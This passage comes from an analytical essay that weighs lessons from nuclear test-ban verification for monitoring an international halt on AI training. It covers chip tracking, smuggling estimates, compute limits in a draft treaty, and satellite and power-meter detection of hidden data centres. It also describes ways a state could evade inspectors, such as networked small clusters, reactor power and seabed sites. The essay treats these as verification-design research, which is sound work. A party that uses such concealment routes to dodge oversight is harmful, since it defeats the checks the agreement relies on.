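The practical lesson is to calibrate instruments on known cases before accusations begin. Suppose a government accuses its rival whenever a reading exceeds the 150-kiloton limit. Half of all legal tests at the limit will trigger an accusation, however good the instruments are. If the government raises the trigger to 300 kilotons and the error factor is two, only one in 40 tests at the limit will trigger an accusation, but half of all 300-kiloton tests will go unchallenged. With an error factor of 1.3, the government can set the trigger at 195 kilotons, keep the same rate of false accusations and catch a 300-kiloton test more than 99% of the time.

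These calculations assume that analysts have already removed any systematic error. They could have done so in 1976 if the treaty had required the two sides to exchange yield data when they signed it, or before the limit took effect, instead of when they ratified it. Once Washington had accused Moscow of cheating, adopting a larger correction also meant admitting that the accusations had been mistaken, and each side had a reason to distrust the other's data.

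Calibration is less useful against methods of cheating that nobody has tried under similar conditions. Records of past explosions at a known test site can help analysts recognise new ones of only a few tons, but China has not acknowledged any decoupled test at Lop Nur that could serve as a comparison. In such cases inspectors have to visit the site, and the 1996 treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Monitors of an AI halt would likewise need readings from data centres doing known, permitted work before they could estimate how often such work looks like forbidden training.

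## Whether better verification produced the test bans

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that reducing uncertainty about compliance helped make test bans possible. If so, a treaty should follow fairly soon after a real improvement in monitoring and cover tests that the improvement made possible to verify. The 1963 treaty fits this pattern poorly, because it banned tests in the air, under water and in outer space but not the underground tests that Project Vela's seismologists were studying.

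### Why the superpowers signed in 1963

The two sides had been proposing partial bans for four years before they agreed on one. In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed to ban only "policeable" tests, those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev refused. In late 1961 the Soviet Union proposed to ban tests in air, water and space immediately and to suspend underground tests until the parties agreed on controls. Washington and London refused because the proposal lacked a control system. On 27 August 1962 they proposed a partial ban that also lacked one, and Moscow refused because underground tests would continue. Richards and Zavales recount that eleven months later both sides accepted a text virtually identical to that draft.

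Better monitoring doesn't explain the change. In 1962, Paul Nitze's Pentagon panel found that the United States could adequately detect tests in the atmosphere and under water but would have difficulty detecting them in outer space. The treaty bans tests in space anyway. The United States launched its first satellites built to detect them about a week after the treaty took effect.

Fallout had meanwhile become a bigger political problem. Between September 1961 and December 1962, the nuclear powers set off more megatons than in any other period of similar length, and radioactivity rose measurably around the world. Several scientists warned in 1962 that iodine-131, a radioactive product of the explosions, had reached dangerous levels and that governments might have to protect the milk supply.

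Another fission product, strontium-90, is chemically similar to calcium, so children's bodies build it into their bones and teeth. Physicians in St. Louis, more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site, began collecting baby teeth in 1958 and found that strontium levels rose most sharply during periods of heavy testing. Knox (2025) writes in *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* that evidence of this kind ultimately convinced leaders to sign the treaty. Knox works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against testing. The survey also continued until 1970, so some of its evidence came too late to influence anyone in 1963. But fallout is the one harm that the treaty addressed, and governments could stop most of it without stopping weapons development.

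The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to want some agreement soon. Richards and Zavales think it convinced the superpowers that they needed better relations. The crisis first brought the two sides closer on inspections, but they never closed the gap between three visits a year and seven. It can therefore explain why they signed an agreement in 1963, but not why they settled for a partial ban.

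A partial ban also did little to constrain the weapons programmes. American strategy was moving away from very large warheads, so there was less need to test in the atmosphere. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the military would recommend the treaty only with four safeguards: an extensive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the bargain came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

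The fourth safeguard complicates the argument from precedent because it means the treaty itself created a reason to fund verification research. This may help explain why seismic monitoring improved most after 1963.

Vela did have some influence on the treaty. Its early results encouraged Washington to propose both a comprehensive and a partial draft in August 1962, and the partial draft became the treaty. Kennedy's negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, still tried first for a comprehensive ban. The only seismologist in his delegation, Frank Press, asked to meet Soviet colleagues and was told that they were all away or unavailable. The Americans gave up on a comprehensive ban after a few days. Richards and Zavales hold that the perceived weakness of seismology "helped strongly" to prevent a comprehensive treaty then, though they also doubt that the Senate would have approved one. On their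 account, uncertainty about verification mattered mainly because it helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 ban.

### A limit that cost little in 1974

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the only one of the three that depended directly on a seismic measurement. The stations of 1958 could already identify most events a fraction the size of its 150-kiloton limit, so detecting a test that large did not require Vela. To check the limit, each government also had to estimate the yield of the other's tests from abroad, which was harder and became possible only with the calibrated instruments and magnitude scales of the 1960s.

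But the ability to measure yield does not explain the treaty's date or its limit. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, could not agree on limits for nuclear missiles in time for their summit in July 1974, and both wanted the summit to produce some agreement. Foreign stations could easily have monitored any limit American officials considered, from 75 to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that Washington probably chose 150 because it would disrupt the American weapons programme least. A limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States no longer conducted very large explosions in Nevada because they had caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could use an Arctic island where it had apparently tested up to about 3,000 kilotons.

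The two governments also gave themselves almost two years before the limit applied. The United States used the time to test new warheads at roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. In 1987 the director of the Livermore laboratory told the Senate that these tests had supplied the data for the warheads of two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and for a new bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. In the 14 years after the limit took effect, the two countries carried out about 500 more underground tests.

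### Good monitoring and no ban

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. In 1969 SIPRI published a study by leading seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. According to Console's *The GSE Story* (2025), the study found that tests of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were detectable in most regions, and that a global network would need about 50 to 100 good stations. The network that governments agreed on in 1996 has 50 main seismic stations. If lack of verification had been the only obstacle, a comprehensive treaty could have followed in the early 1970s.

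Secrecy caused a little of the delay. Some of the best evidence that surface waves could distinguish small explosions from earthquakes dates from 1971, but it stayed secret for several years. American governments also asked for stricter verification as the instruments improved, and Reagan's officials did this over yield estimates.

The history of one seismic station suggests that political relations between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered more than better verification. President Carter reopened talks on a comprehensive ban in the late 1970s, and in 1979 his delegation proposed putting an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk without waiting for agreement on a wider network. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, although inspectors and foreign instruments on Soviet soil had been the hardest issue in 1963. But by then it had intervened in Afghanistan, Washington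 had tightened its controls on technology exports, and the United States decided that it could not supply the seismograph.

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. It opposed further limits on testing as contrary to the national interest, regardless of what instruments could detect. Some of its officials promoted CORRTEX, the on-site method of measuring yield, partly because it would slow the movement towards a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several American administrations to stop developing weapons that needed tests. They also point to a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether a ban was verifiable opposed it.

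The two authors are partisans, but Obninsk and the refusal of 1985 support their view. Even so, they write that progress was no longer seriously constrained by technical limits on monitoring, "as it once was", so they accept that those limits had seriously constrained it earlier. Some opponents also sincerely believed that a few small, well-hidden tests would matter. Seismologists could lower the detection threshold but never remove it, so their research was unlikely to produce a result that would satisfy those opponents.

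### Why testing stopped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1989 | Two Soviet underground tests in Kazakhstan leak radioactive material |
| October 1990 | The Soviet Union carries out its last test, in the Arctic |
| August 1991 | Kazakhstan closes the Semipalatinsk test site |
| October 1991 | Mikhail Gorbachev announces a one-year moratorium |
| April 1992 | France suspends its tests |
| October 1992 | President Bush signs a moratorium into law |
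| January 1994 | Negotiations on a comprehensive treaty begin in Geneva |
| September 1996 | The UN General Assembly adopts the treaty |

The order of events suggests that political change came before better verification. After the leaks of 1989, Olzhas Suleimenov called a protest meeting in Kazakhstan at two days' notice, and 5,000 people came. He won a seat in the Soviet parliament on a programme that included closing the test site. The Soviet Union moved its testing to the Arctic, where Boris Yeltsin campaigned against it before becoming Russian president. As the Cold War ended, the Soviet Union and the United States also had less need for new warheads.

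Congress forced President George H. W. Bush to accept a halt to American testing. He tried to prevent this in July 1992 by limiting tests to six a year, for safety and reliability only. Congress passed a stricter law in September, and the Arms Control Association records that he signed it on 2 October. The law stopped American tests until July 1993, then allowed at most 15 more, mainly to make existing weapons safer. It banned testing after 1996 unless another country tested after that date. It also required the next administration to report on its preparations for resuming talks on a comprehensive ban.

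None of these moratoria came with agreed monitoring, which counts against the idea that states will stop only when they can verify one another's compliance. But the American law made a permanent halt conditional on what other countries did, and Congress could hardly have relied on that condition if the United States could not tell whether they were testing. After thirty years of seismology, the United States could recognise any test of substantial size. Seismology therefore made a real contribution, although it is hard to say how many votes in Congress depended on it.

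Ending tests had also become easier to accept because the laboratories were finding other ways to maintain existing weapons. Under the American programme, called stockpile stewardship, scientists inspect ageing warheads, run experiments without a nuclear explosion, and simulate the rest by computer. Each year the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command certify every type of weapon. The programme replaced some of what tests had provided, which weakened the objection that a country needed tests to maintain its own weapons. Better verification could not have answered that objection, because verification is a way of checking on rivals.

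The deadline for a comprehensive test ban came from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. That treaty was due for renewal in 1995, and countries without nuclear weapons wanted an end to testing in return for extending it indefinitely. The nuclear powers accepted 1996 as the target. France broke its moratorium for a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996, and China tested until July 1996. Both governments collected data before they accepted the limit, as governments had in 1974.

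The Geneva conference required consensus, which India refused to join, mainly because the draft treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Negotiations ended on 9 August 1996 without agreement. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international federation of physicians against nuclear war, describes how supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The last serious objection in Geneva was therefore about disarmament, which better seismology could not have resolved.

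### Twenty years of preparation

The best case for verification research rests on the Group of Scientific Experts, a committee of seismologists from many countries that met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, attended a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973. They concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that scientists needed a standing group with a clear mandate from governments. The disarmament conference created one on 22 July 1976. American and Indian scientists came to the first session, and the Soviet Union and East Germany joined within a year.

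The conference asked the group to specify a system, not to judge whether a ban was desirable. The system would have three parts: a network of existing and planned stations, a way to exchange their data promptly, and centres that could use the data to locate and identify events. Console, who served on the group for Italy, describes how its members divided the data into two levels. For every signal, a station would report a few measurements, such as the arrival time, frequency and height of the wave. It would send the full recording only on request, for events of special interest.

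The division was a response to slow communications. In the 1970s the stations sent their reports by telex over the weather services' network, at about 80 bits per second. By 1991 the participants were exchanging 3.1 megabytes a day by satellite. Sending one day's data by telex would have taken more than three and a half days.

The group tested its designs in three worldwide trials.

| Trial | Dates | What the participants tried |
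|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 1984 | Exchanging brief measurements, mostly over the weather network |
| GSETT-2 | 1991 | Exchanging measurements and full recordings over high-speed links |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | Running a prototype of a single international data centre |

The group used up to four experimental data centres for the first two trials, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, and switched to one for the third. Because the participants mostly practised on natural earthquakes, they could rehearse the whole system without a treaty, and without anyone having to admit to a test or submit to an inspection. That probably made it easier for Soviet and American scientists to keep working together through the early 1980s, when relations between their governments were very poor.

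When negotiations began in 1994, much of the monitoring network's design already existed. The plan for the third trial had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and the final treaty has 50 and 120. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results and its members' expertise, which let them take advantage of a "window of political opportunity". The three authors took part in this work and might overrate its influence, but the similarity between the trial network and the treaty network supports their account.

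A rough comparison suggests that this may have saved years. The group took eight years to reach its first trial and fifteen to reach its second, while the diplomats had about two and a half years to negotiate the whole treaty. The group spent some of its time waiting for better computers and communications, so a determined programme starting in 1994 would have moved faster, but it would still have had trouble finishing by 1996. In 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and in 1999 the US Senate voted the treaty down. If governments had received the text four years later, few might have been ready to sign it.

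Project Vela was an American defence programme that produced methods and instruments, and some of its purposes stayed secret from the countries that hosted its instruments. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, turned such methods into a joint system whose workings every participant could examine. A government that cites only Vela as its model may fund the instruments and neglect the work that made other states willing to rely on them.

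### The monitoring system

The 1996 treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 337 facilities. Its designers modelled the other networks on the seismic one.

| Type of facility | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Record waves in the ground and send data continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Record waves in the ground and send data on request |
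| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Listen for sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Listen for very deep sound in the air |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Sample the air for radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Analyse samples from the stations |

Seismic records can show that an event was an explosion, but a large chemical charge produces much the same waves as a nuclear one. Radioactive material is the direct evidence of a nuclear test, but a well-contained explosion may release none for a long time, or too little to detect. Analysts therefore use the two together, taking the place and time from the seismic signal and using wind data to work out where any radioactive gas should have drifted.

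A data centre in Vienna processes the recordings and sends them to every country that has signed the treaty. The member states must judge for themselves whether an event was a violation, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, relies on its own secretariat for such judgements. Ringdal and colleagues note that each state therefore needs its own experts. Norway's are at NORSAR. A small country without seismologists has to trust someone else's, and even a large country's experts can be wrong for years, as they were in the 1980s.

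Building the system has taken much longer than designing it. Research had produced a tested design by 1996, but most of the equipment came later. According to KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, 307 facilities are now certified.

### What inspectors could do

The 1996 treaty resolved the dispute over inspection quotas by dropping the quota. Any member state may request an inspection, using data from the monitoring system or data lawfully obtained through its own national technical means. An Executive Council of 51 states has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favour. A suspected state can escape inspection if 22 members vote against the request or abstain. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection in 1958, but under these rules it could not have blocked one alone.

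Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They may search one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across in any direction. That limit is five times the area that the Soviet Union offered in 1960. The inspected state may shield secrets that have nothing to do with a test. Drilling for radioactive rock needs separate approval from the Council.

The limit on an inspection's area can still be a problem for the smallest events. The two positions published for the June 2020 events near China's test site are about 60 km apart, so a single inspection could not cover both. This will not matter in practice until the treaty is in force.

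### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but ratification required the approval of two thirds of the senators voting. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Republican opponents mainly argued that the treaty would hinder efforts to modernise the American arsenal and that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected.

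Verification was thus a large part of the public case against the treaty, three decades after seismologists had reached the standard of 1963. This was partly because the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, so a senator could always truthfully say that it was not fully verifiable. Negotiators had avoided this problem in 1963 and 1974 by exempting the tests that were hardest to monitor.

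Better monitoring alone would probably not have changed the result. The treaty fell about 19 votes short, and the worry about the American arsenal would have remained even if monitoring were certain to detect every foreign test. Stockpile stewardship was only a few years old, and nobody could yet show that it would work for decades.

Later evidence addressed both objections. In 2002 the National Academies reported that cheating too small to detect would threaten American security much less than having no treaty, since many more countries might then develop sophisticated weapons. In a second report, in 2012, they concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests as long as it paid for the work. They also concluded that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy strategic weapons that went beyond their existing experience, and that such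 tests would probably be detectable even if the two countries tried to hide them.

These findings did not revive the treaty. President Obama had promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but his party then lost six Senate seats and he spent his effort on New START, an agreement with Russia on long-range weapons. The first Trump administration declined to resubmit the test ban to the Senate. President Biden supported it but did not ask for a vote. Ratification was, if anything, less likely in 2012 than in 1999, even though the technical case had become stronger.

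### The treaty in 2026

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the CTBT on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). This did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44 states whose ratification is required. Those states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. The treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Nine ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

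Russia withdrew its ratification to mirror the American position, but it remains a signatory. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the ban, Russia must therefore still do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The same duty applies to the United States and China.

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, which he accused of testing. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and none had followed by September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia and China deny the accusations and that the UN's disarmament chief warned of reciprocal tests and an arms race. The monitoring system also has funding problems that threaten its work, according to *EU urges nuclear ban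 treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the monitoring system works better than its negotiators envisaged but could miss very small tests. He wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites without waiting for the treaty to take effect. One model is a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency. Under it, the United States, Russia and China would observe one another's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and would bring radiation detectors to confirm that no such reaction occurred. Campaigners had suggested something similar in 2005, but some governments called it premature.

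Hruby's proposal would cover experiments too small for any distant seismometer to detect, and the necessary detectors already exist. The proposal dates from 2023 but has not been carried out because it lacks the support of the three governments.

### Sufficient, necessary or ready in time

Verification research was not enough by itself to bring about a comprehensive test ban. The wait for a treaty continued long after the late 1960s, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, although its monitoring system can detect far smaller explosions than anyone required in 1963. People who say that the research "made the test bans possible" may mean that it was sufficient, but they may also mean one of several weaker claims.

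A more careful claim is that none of the treaties would have been reached without the research. For the 1963 treaty, this is false of seismological research. It is probably true for the 1974 treaty, because its limit depended on estimating yields from abroad. The 1996 treaty is harder to judge. It is hard to imagine an American president signing a total ban without a credible way to detect underground tests, and distrust had helped to block such a ban in 1963. But governments sometimes accept limits they cannot check, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system.

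The fate of unverified agreements is a better argument for verification than the claim that states never make them. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. From late 1958, the three nuclear powers observed a testing moratorium with no agreed monitoring. The Soviet Union ended it on 31 August 1961 and began its most extensive test series up to then, which it had evidently been preparing for some time. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case that looked like preparation for new tests. Seismometers would not have revealed the Soviet preparations, so a state that fears a sudden breakout needs to monitor preparations as well as explosions.

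The evidence best supports the more modest claim that research weakened one objection to a ban, that it could not be verified, and made a ban easier to adopt once governments wanted one. When the Cold War ended and several governments wanted a ban at the same time, they had a tested design for a monitoring system and a group of experts who had worked together for years. The Arms Control Association credits the treaty to citizens' campaigns, scientific research and negotiation together. That seems about right, although the association campaigned for the treaty and would be expected to mention campaigning. Research also made the remaining disagreement clearer, because by the late 1980s officials who wanted to keep testing found it harder to present that preference as doubt about verification.

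This is enough to support the Institute for Progress's claim that the ability to verify is "often necessary" for an agreement. Tim Fist's stronger claim, that the seismic network "enabled an agreement to happen", is true only with the qualification that governments had first come to want the agreement for other reasons. An AI verification programme justified in this way is a bet that the United States and China may some day want a halt and will then have little time to prepare one.

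The value of doing verification research early also depends on how long a design stays useful. Seismologists could refine a single system for twenty years because neither the Earth nor the physics of explosions changed. AI chips and training methods change every few years, so researchers would have to keep redesigning their instruments until politicians needed them.

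## Finding the chips: what could reveal an undeclared data centre

Seismologists could monitor underground tests from abroad because an explosion shakes the ground whether or not the country that set it off cooperates. Computation sends no such signal across borders, even though it uses a lot of energy. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so roughly every eight days it gives off as much energy as the Rainier test did. But Rainier released its energy in an instant, which started waves that travelled thousands of kilometres through rock, while a data centre releases its energy steadily as warm air or water, which soon mixes with its surroundings. A factory that uses as much power gives off as much heat, so a monitor who measured the heat still would not know what was inside the building.

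To find an undeclared data centre, monitors would have to look for the chips, electricity, cooling, building and staff it needs. A government can hide some of these, and would have less to hide at a smaller site.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The smallest site that monitors must be able to find depends on what the treaty forbids. One of the most detailed draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

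| Limit | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report any larger training run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train a new model |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must register any larger cluster of chips and keep it in a monitored facility |

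The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier when MIRI wrote the draft, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's researchers wanted a margin of safety in case better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four, including MIRI's, set a ceiling on training, and the other three ceilings are 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

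The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to break. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision the draft uses for counting, and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones is a reasonable figure for a long run. The time that N chips need to reach the ban is then

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{N \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \text{ seconds}$$

For 1,000 chips this is 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and for 16 chips it is about five years. The draft gives shorter times, 11.7 days and two years, because it assumes that the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast, and keeps them busier. On either assumption, breaking the treaty with an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would take years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

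A cheat could instead link many small clusters over the internet. The draft forbids this, but an inspector who found one cluster of legal size could not easily prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added a limit on memory after simulating such networks. An unregistered cluster may now have no more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. If a cheat used older chips with a third of the H100's speed but the same memory, the limit on speed alone would allow 48 in each cluster, and the memory limit reduces that to 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and multiplies the number of clusters needed by five. A cheat would then need tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to visit every one.

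### Following chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print these chips' finest features. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips also need. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore count new chips and follow them through packaging, testing and assembly to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work because a secret factory for such chips is not feasible today and governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

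The concentration of production also causes diplomatic problems. Most of it is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The draft agreement suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. China is also building its own supply chain, so a scheme that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would miss a growing share of the chips that most concern Washington.

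Chip accounting has an advantage over seismology because manufacturers know how many chips they have made. Inspectors can subtract the chips they have located to learn how many are missing, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with uranium and plutonium. Seismologists did not know how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union should have in a year, so they could not tell whether an unexplained signal was one too many. The draft would require each country to register its clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a government could not account for missing chips by claiming they had been scrapped.

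### Accounting for chips already sold

Tracking chips at the factory doesn't cover those already sold. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not name. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

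Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites and draws only on public sources, accounts for just 15% of the stock of chips. Governments could find far more of the chips within their own borders, because they can demand sales records, require owners to register and interview the technicians who install the equipment. An agreement would need their help, but a government hiding chips would not give it honestly.

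The required accuracy is also very high. If inspectors located 99% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would still be missing, and a state that gathered those in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours. To be sure that fewer than 1,000 were missing, inspectors would have to account for all but one chip in 20,000. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the total, in reply to people who say that newly made chips will soon outnumber the old ones. Hidden chips do become less useful over time, because most last only a few years.

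Smuggling into China is the best available test of how well chip accounting works without a treaty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

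Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it counted the almost 300,000 chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to buyers, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it estimated how many sellers there were in China and how many chips each one sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 chips and the second about 700,000. This agreement is encouraging, but the first figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10% and 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

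This uncertainty also affects estimates of China's total. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Including smuggled chips, the total could have been between 1.5 and 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as unanswered. If China declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents, that could be its full stock or only slightly more than half of it.

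Counting chips can reveal that some are missing, but not where they went. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, a cloud company in Singapore imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. About 50,000 might therefore be missing, but nobody has proved that they reached China.

Under a treaty, smuggling of new chips would probably be less common than the current figures suggest. Export controls have no inspectors at the factories, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. A treaty would make China one of the parties obliged to stop the trade. But many owners would still have chips that were smuggled earlier and bought through middlemen, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

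### What satellites and power meters can show

A large new data centre is much easier to find than a stock of old chips. Satellite images show the land being cleared and then the buildings going up, often for a year or more before the site opens. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. It can also estimate what is inside. For Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, it combined images of the cooling equipment with regulatory filings and data on the chips available, and estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts.

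Google did not try to hide that site, and its size made it easier to find. The table lists the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for smaller sites, and how long each site would take to reach the ban's limit on computation if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | 7 hours | A very large site with substations and transmission lines |
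| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or a supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners |
| 16 | About 0.016 megawatts | 5 years | Nothing distinctive |

Satellite images become unreliable for finding data centres below around 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site needs about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on one would stand out. Below 10 megawatts, owners can use the same cooling equipment as other businesses. The evidence for this threshold is thin. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below.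 Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Monitors also have to know where to look. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI finds many sites through news reports and permits before it turns to images, and warns that some data centres below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to appear in any of these. A government could systematically search images of an entire country, but at much greater expense.

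Electricity records help narrow the search, because a data centre uses nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. There are several hundred to more than a thousand data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore as inconclusive as the signal on the seismic record from Alaska. The draft agreement would address this by sending inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

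An owner can also avoid drawing power from the grid. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much. A government with such reactors could power a large site without a transmission line that would show up in satellite images.

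More efficient chips will weaken all these signs. Epoch AI's figures for Omaha work out at about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent today. It expects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. A site under 10 megawatts could then hold up to about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400. This is one reason the draft agreement restricts research on more efficient chips.

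Other instruments work only at close range or are easy to defeat. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but that traffic stays inside the building, so someone intercepting communications outside would see little of it. Seismometers can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even from an underground site, but only if someone places them nearby, whereas Vela's instruments worked from thousands of kilometres away.

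Nearly all of these methods need the other side's consent or a covert operation on its territory. Aircraft need permission to fly over, and power monitoring needs cooperation from electricity companies. Satellites are the main exception, but they miss smaller sites. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which would give the United States some evidence that did not depend on China's cooperation.

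### Hiding a data centre under the sea

The nearest AI counterpart to the theory of the big hole is a data centre on the seabed, where water would carry the heat away. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, worked out whether anyone would notice one with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a current of speed v carries heat P away through a layer of water w wide and d deep, the water warms by

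$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c \, v \, w \, d}$$

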